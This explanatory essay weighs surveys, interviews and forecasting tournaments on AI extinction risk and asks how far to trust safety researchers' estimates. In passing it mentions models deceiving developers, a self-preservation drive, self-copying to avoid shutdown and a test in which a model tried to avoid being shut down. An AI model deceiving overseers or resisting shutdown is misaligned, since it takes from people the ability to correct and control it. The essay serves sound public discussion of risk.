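The attendees differed widely about the risk to humanity's survival. The middle half of their estimates ran from 14% to 50%, the lowest was 5% and the highest 95%. Nine people said 70% or more. They agreed much more closely about dates, with the middle half of their forecasts for artificial general intelligence falling between 2031 and 2036. People who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

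Nobody in the summit survey's published results put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI below 5%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants were specialists and people with outstanding forecasting records, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The tournament question left out disempowerment, but that can't explain the difference at the lower end. The summit survey mostly covers the upper part of the range of informed opinion.

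An older survey, of people a little closer to the companies, shows the same mix of agreement and disagreement. In early 2021, researchers on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, what would become Anthropic and several non-profits were asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. Of those who answered, 91% put the chance at 10% or more. People who work on the problem almost all think the risk is substantial, as one would expect, but that still leaves them a great deal to disagree about.

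In the 17 interviews, the interviewer heard more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, at least partly, the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like today's language models, while four thought it would be quite different. Six named interpretability as the most promising research, but two spoke against it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered it essential because he saw no other way to rule out that a model is deceiving its developers. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who works on interpretability, called it "big if true". Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted relatively more effort to go into testing models' behavior from the outside.

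The interviewees also disagreed about the companies. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad for the world, and three thought the safety community was too cosy with them. Gleave wanted more voices independent of corporate interests. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because releasing ChatGPT widely had made governments pay attention.

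Differences this large are hard to reconcile with a group that enforces a common view. They are compatible with a milder problem, in which people argue freely about everything except the belief that brought them together. Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber requires agreement only on core beliefs, so its members could still disagree endlessly about interpretability. But the disagreement does mean that no single researcher's p(doom) can be treated as the view of "the safety people".

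### The sceptics' own circles

The echo chamber question also applies to people who dismiss the risk, since they too choose whom they associate with. In her interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun said that "doomer" had become almost a slur in Silicon Valley. More enthusiastic technologists use it for anyone who wants to slow or regulate AI, and it suggests a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Sun thinks that the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work and that lobbyists and others in Washington have found it an extremely effective insult.

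This is closer to Nguyen's echo chamber than anything in the 17 interviews, because the label gives people a reason to ignore a whole group before its members have spoken. But it is one journalist's account, and low status is not quite the same as a reputation for being wrong. Sun adds that the label does less harm to technical safety research, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

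The suspicion that warnings are marketing can work in a similar way. People who hold it firmly enough will dismiss even sincere warnings as marketing, so they can no longer learn anything from a lab employee who is frightened. Safety researchers who assume every reassurance is motivated by someone's salary have the same problem.

Sceptical academics may also hear little from the other side, if the ridicule that Field and colleagues' interviewees described keeps worried colleagues quiet. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 68.2% of collaborations involving an ethics researcher were with another ethics researcher, close to the 73.5% for safety. Sunstein's mechanisms should also make a calm group calmer where colleagues admire composure.

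Safety teams may also share a bubble with the rest of their company. Sun described AI researchers in San Francisco who look forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure and don't realise how unpopular the idea is with Americans who want to work. On a question like that, a safety researcher could represent her colleagues well while all of them were out of touch with the public.

### Which tests has anybody run?

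Researchers have measured only one of these faults, limited contact, on a large scale, and Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship counts cover people who publish at conferences, not company safety teams. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether safety researchers, or their critics, give an argument less weight because of who makes it.

Most evidence on polarisation comes from laboratory groups discussing subjects other than AI. The Harvard event measured changes of opinion about extinction, but only over about an hour and in an audience that came to hear one speaker. In 1999 Sunstein could find no study of groups that discuss the same subject repeatedly, as a safety team does over several years. A proper test would ask people the same questions before they join a safety team and at intervals afterwards. It would also need a comparison group, to separate the effect of talking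 with colleagues from the effect of test results.

MATS already has its applicants' rankings of AI risks. If it asked the fellows and the applicants who narrowly missed a place to rank the risks again in two years, the difference between the two groups would give a first estimate of how much being in the field changes people's minds.

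## How much should an outsider discount the views of safety researchers?

A good survey could check whether Jacob Coxon was right when he wrote that "the people building AI" fear extinction, but no survey of staff could show how dangerous AI is. A safety team that disagrees with the other 96% of its company does not represent opinion there, but it may still be right about the danger, and a company whose staff all agree may be wrong. Outsiders therefore have to decide separately how far to trust safety researchers to represent their colleagues' views and how far to trust their judgment of the risk.

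Safety researchers have two obvious weaknesses as judges of AI risk. Many of them chose the work because they already thought AI was dangerous, so most of a safety team can be worried even if most qualified people aren't. Their careers also depend on the problem being real, and a researcher who concluded that alignment was easy would weaken the case for her own team's budget. Colleagues who train models have the opposite interest, because they would rather believe that their work is safe, so an outsider can't avoid self-interest by asking them instead.

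Few people have spent as long studying AI risk as safety researchers, and they test models before the public sees them. Pretraining researchers also work with unreleased models, so access alone can't make safety staff better informed than everyone else at the company. But looking for dangerous behaviour is their job, and they probably see more of it than a colleague who uses the same model to write code.

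### Selection on belief and selection on knowledge

Most philosophers of religion believe in God, although most philosophers don't. Studying the arguments may have convinced them, or believers may have been more likely to take up the subject. Their agreement is some evidence for their conclusion if the arguments convinced them, but little evidence if most of them already believed.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A town thinks there is a 10% chance that its bridge is unsafe. An engineer who inspects an unsafe bridge calls it unsafe 80% of the time, and one who inspects a sound bridge wrongly calls it unsafe 10% of the time. The town can update its estimate with Bayes' rule:

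odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if unsafe / chance of the warning if sound)

Suppose the odds that a bridge is unsafe start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. An engineer picked at random is eight times as likely to give a warning if the bridge is unsafe as if it is sound, so a warning changes the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If the town picked engineers by an exam in metal fatigue, which is selection on knowledge, they would make fewer mistakes and a warning would be worth even more. A campaign group that admitted only people who think the bridge is unsafe would be selecting on belief. Its members would give the same warning about a sound bridge, so the probability would stay at 10%.

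Safety teams probably fall between these extremes. Suppose engineers inspect the bridge before deciding whether to join a safety committee, and those who think it unsafe are five times as likely to join. Then 95% of the members will say the bridge is unsafe if it is, and 36% will say so even if it is sound.

| Who speaks | Chance the bridge is unsafe, if they say it is | Chance it is unsafe, if they say it is sound |
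|---|---|---|
| Engineer picked at random | 47% | 2.4% |
| Committee member | 23% | 0.8% |
| Campaign member | 10% | (never says so) |

A warning from a member of the bridge safety committee still counts, but much less than one from a random engineer. Reassurance from a member counts for more, because few people who think a bridge is sound join its safety committee. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who says that some danger is smaller than she expected deserves particular attention. The table covers one speaker at a time, and warnings from ten committee members who read the same inspection report and discussed it with each other are not independent.

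### Do people worry because they know more?

If safety researchers were selected mainly on knowledge, people who know more about AI safety should be more concerned. Field (2025) looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey separate from the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were PhD students, and roughly 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

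Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, industry staff 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%. Those shares are consistent with 86 responses, which would mean about eight safety researchers and 14 industry staff. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
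|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

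The safety researchers differed greatly from the other respondents on whether the risks are overstated, but much less on whether researchers should be concerned. Across all respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and wanted more caution. The clusters are loose, because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in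 the other.

Many respondents barely knew the basic concepts of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on). Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some specialist terms outside safety, as 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool of machine learning, or had only heard the name.

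Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more concerned. Only 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

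The survey can't show that knowing more about AI safety makes people worry more, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. A career in the field could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. The eight or so safety researchers might account for most of the correlation. Their average rating on whether the risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which seems plausible for people on a safety fellowship, the correlation would be about 0.093 × 0.907 × 1.4 × 1.5, or 0.18 in size, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

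Field also ran an experiment that could, in principle, separate cause from effect, randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people split among four passages, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

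### People who heard the other side at length

Safety researchers who changed their minds on the job would be very useful witnesses, whether they joined calm and became alarmed by what they saw or joined alarmed and calmed down, but nobody has published a count of either group. The next best evidence is the opinion of people who weren't hired to worry about AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% p(doom) "not unreasonable", though Hinton added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has put it below 1%, so an outsider can find an eminent researcher who holds either view.

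A structured debate avoids this kind of picking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week exercise in spring 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. They had therefore been selected in much the same way as many safety researchers.

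At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risk after GPT-4's release.

The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This counts against the idea that sceptics would become alarmed if they only knew the arguments. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, since the organisers picked these people because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views are hard to move. The result also counts a little against the echo chamber theory, because the concerned participants answered determined critics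 for weeks and kept most of their concern.

The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. They said they would be more persuaded by demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

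Some of the gap came from the definition of existential catastrophe and the cutoff date. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. A future in which AI ran everything and people lived comfortably would not count. When the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

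### Whose forecasts have come true?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction because, as Harford points out, setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory test. But the people who make such forecasts also make others that can be scored. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers expected the two groups to converge after they had talked and competed for prizes, but the groups did not.

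By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, everyone had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had done so the most. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Specialists had given that a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

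This is a weaker reason to trust the more worried group than it looks, because the specialists had also expected fast progress in climate technology. They forecast that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters said $4.50. It cost $7.50. If specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, their accuracy will depend on whether the field happens to move quickly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about existential risks than those who did badly.

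Forecasts of AI progress continue to lag behind actual progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. A year earlier, most of the panel's forecasts had fallen far short of the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). An outsider therefore has some reason to lean towards the views of people at the labs on the speed of AI progress.

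Someone who is right about the speed of AI progress may still be wrong about extinction, which also requires that the systems turn against people or fall into the wrong hands, and that nobody stops them. The panel's next survey helps separate these questions. It asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years if AI progress by 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid enough to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers.

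| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts' figure for 2050 is 5%, half of Evan Hubinger's minimum of 10%, although his estimate was for everyone dying within ten years. He and the panel therefore disagree about more than speed, and most of the gap would have remained even if the experts had fully accepted his timetable.

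Without either condition, the experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts these with Dario Amodei's 25%. It describes that figure as his estimate of human extinction within a few decades, although the words Axios quoted were vaguer. The institute now publishes forecasts by language models too. Harford reports that these forecasts give a chance of AI killing about a billion people of below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The forecasts are hardly independent, because the models learned from human writing, including surveys like these.

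A more basic objection applies to everyone who gives a number. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in autumn 2026, argues that such estimates, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts policymakers see, don't come from a validated method. If that is right, neither Hubinger's 10% nor a sceptic's 0.12% deserves much authority as a number, and a low estimate is not the cautious default.

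### Reading a claim about what most people at the labs believe

A reader who meets the sentence "most people at the labs believe AI could kill everyone" can apply a few rules.

- Ask who did the counting. If nobody did, read the sentence as "most of the people I talk to about this believe it". That may be true and still describe a small part of the company.

- Look for the event and the deadline, because "disaster" can mean almost anything. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same panel gave 2% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same date. Someone could accurately report either figure as what experts think about AI disasters.

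- Check whether the speaker's job makes the statement predictable. Alarm from somebody hired to build or sell models tells you more than the same alarm from a safety team, and reassurance from a safety team tells you more than reassurance from sales.

- Separate what the speaker has seen from what they conclude. If a safety researcher says that a model tried to avoid being shut down in a test, ask for the test. Other people can repeat it, and the result doesn't depend on how worried she was when she took the job. Her estimate of extinction depends on many further judgements, and it deserves a much larger discount.

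- Apply the same treatment to sceptics. Superforecasters have excellent records, but they underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did.

- Don't lower your estimate of the danger just because the claim about staff turns out to be false. If a survey found that only 15% of lab employees expected a catastrophe, "most people at the labs" would be wrong. The 15% would still have their reasons, and so would the 85%.

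- Work out whether the discount changes what you would do. Cutting Hubinger's 10% by nine-tenths leaves 1%. One of the sceptics in the 2023 debate wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk.
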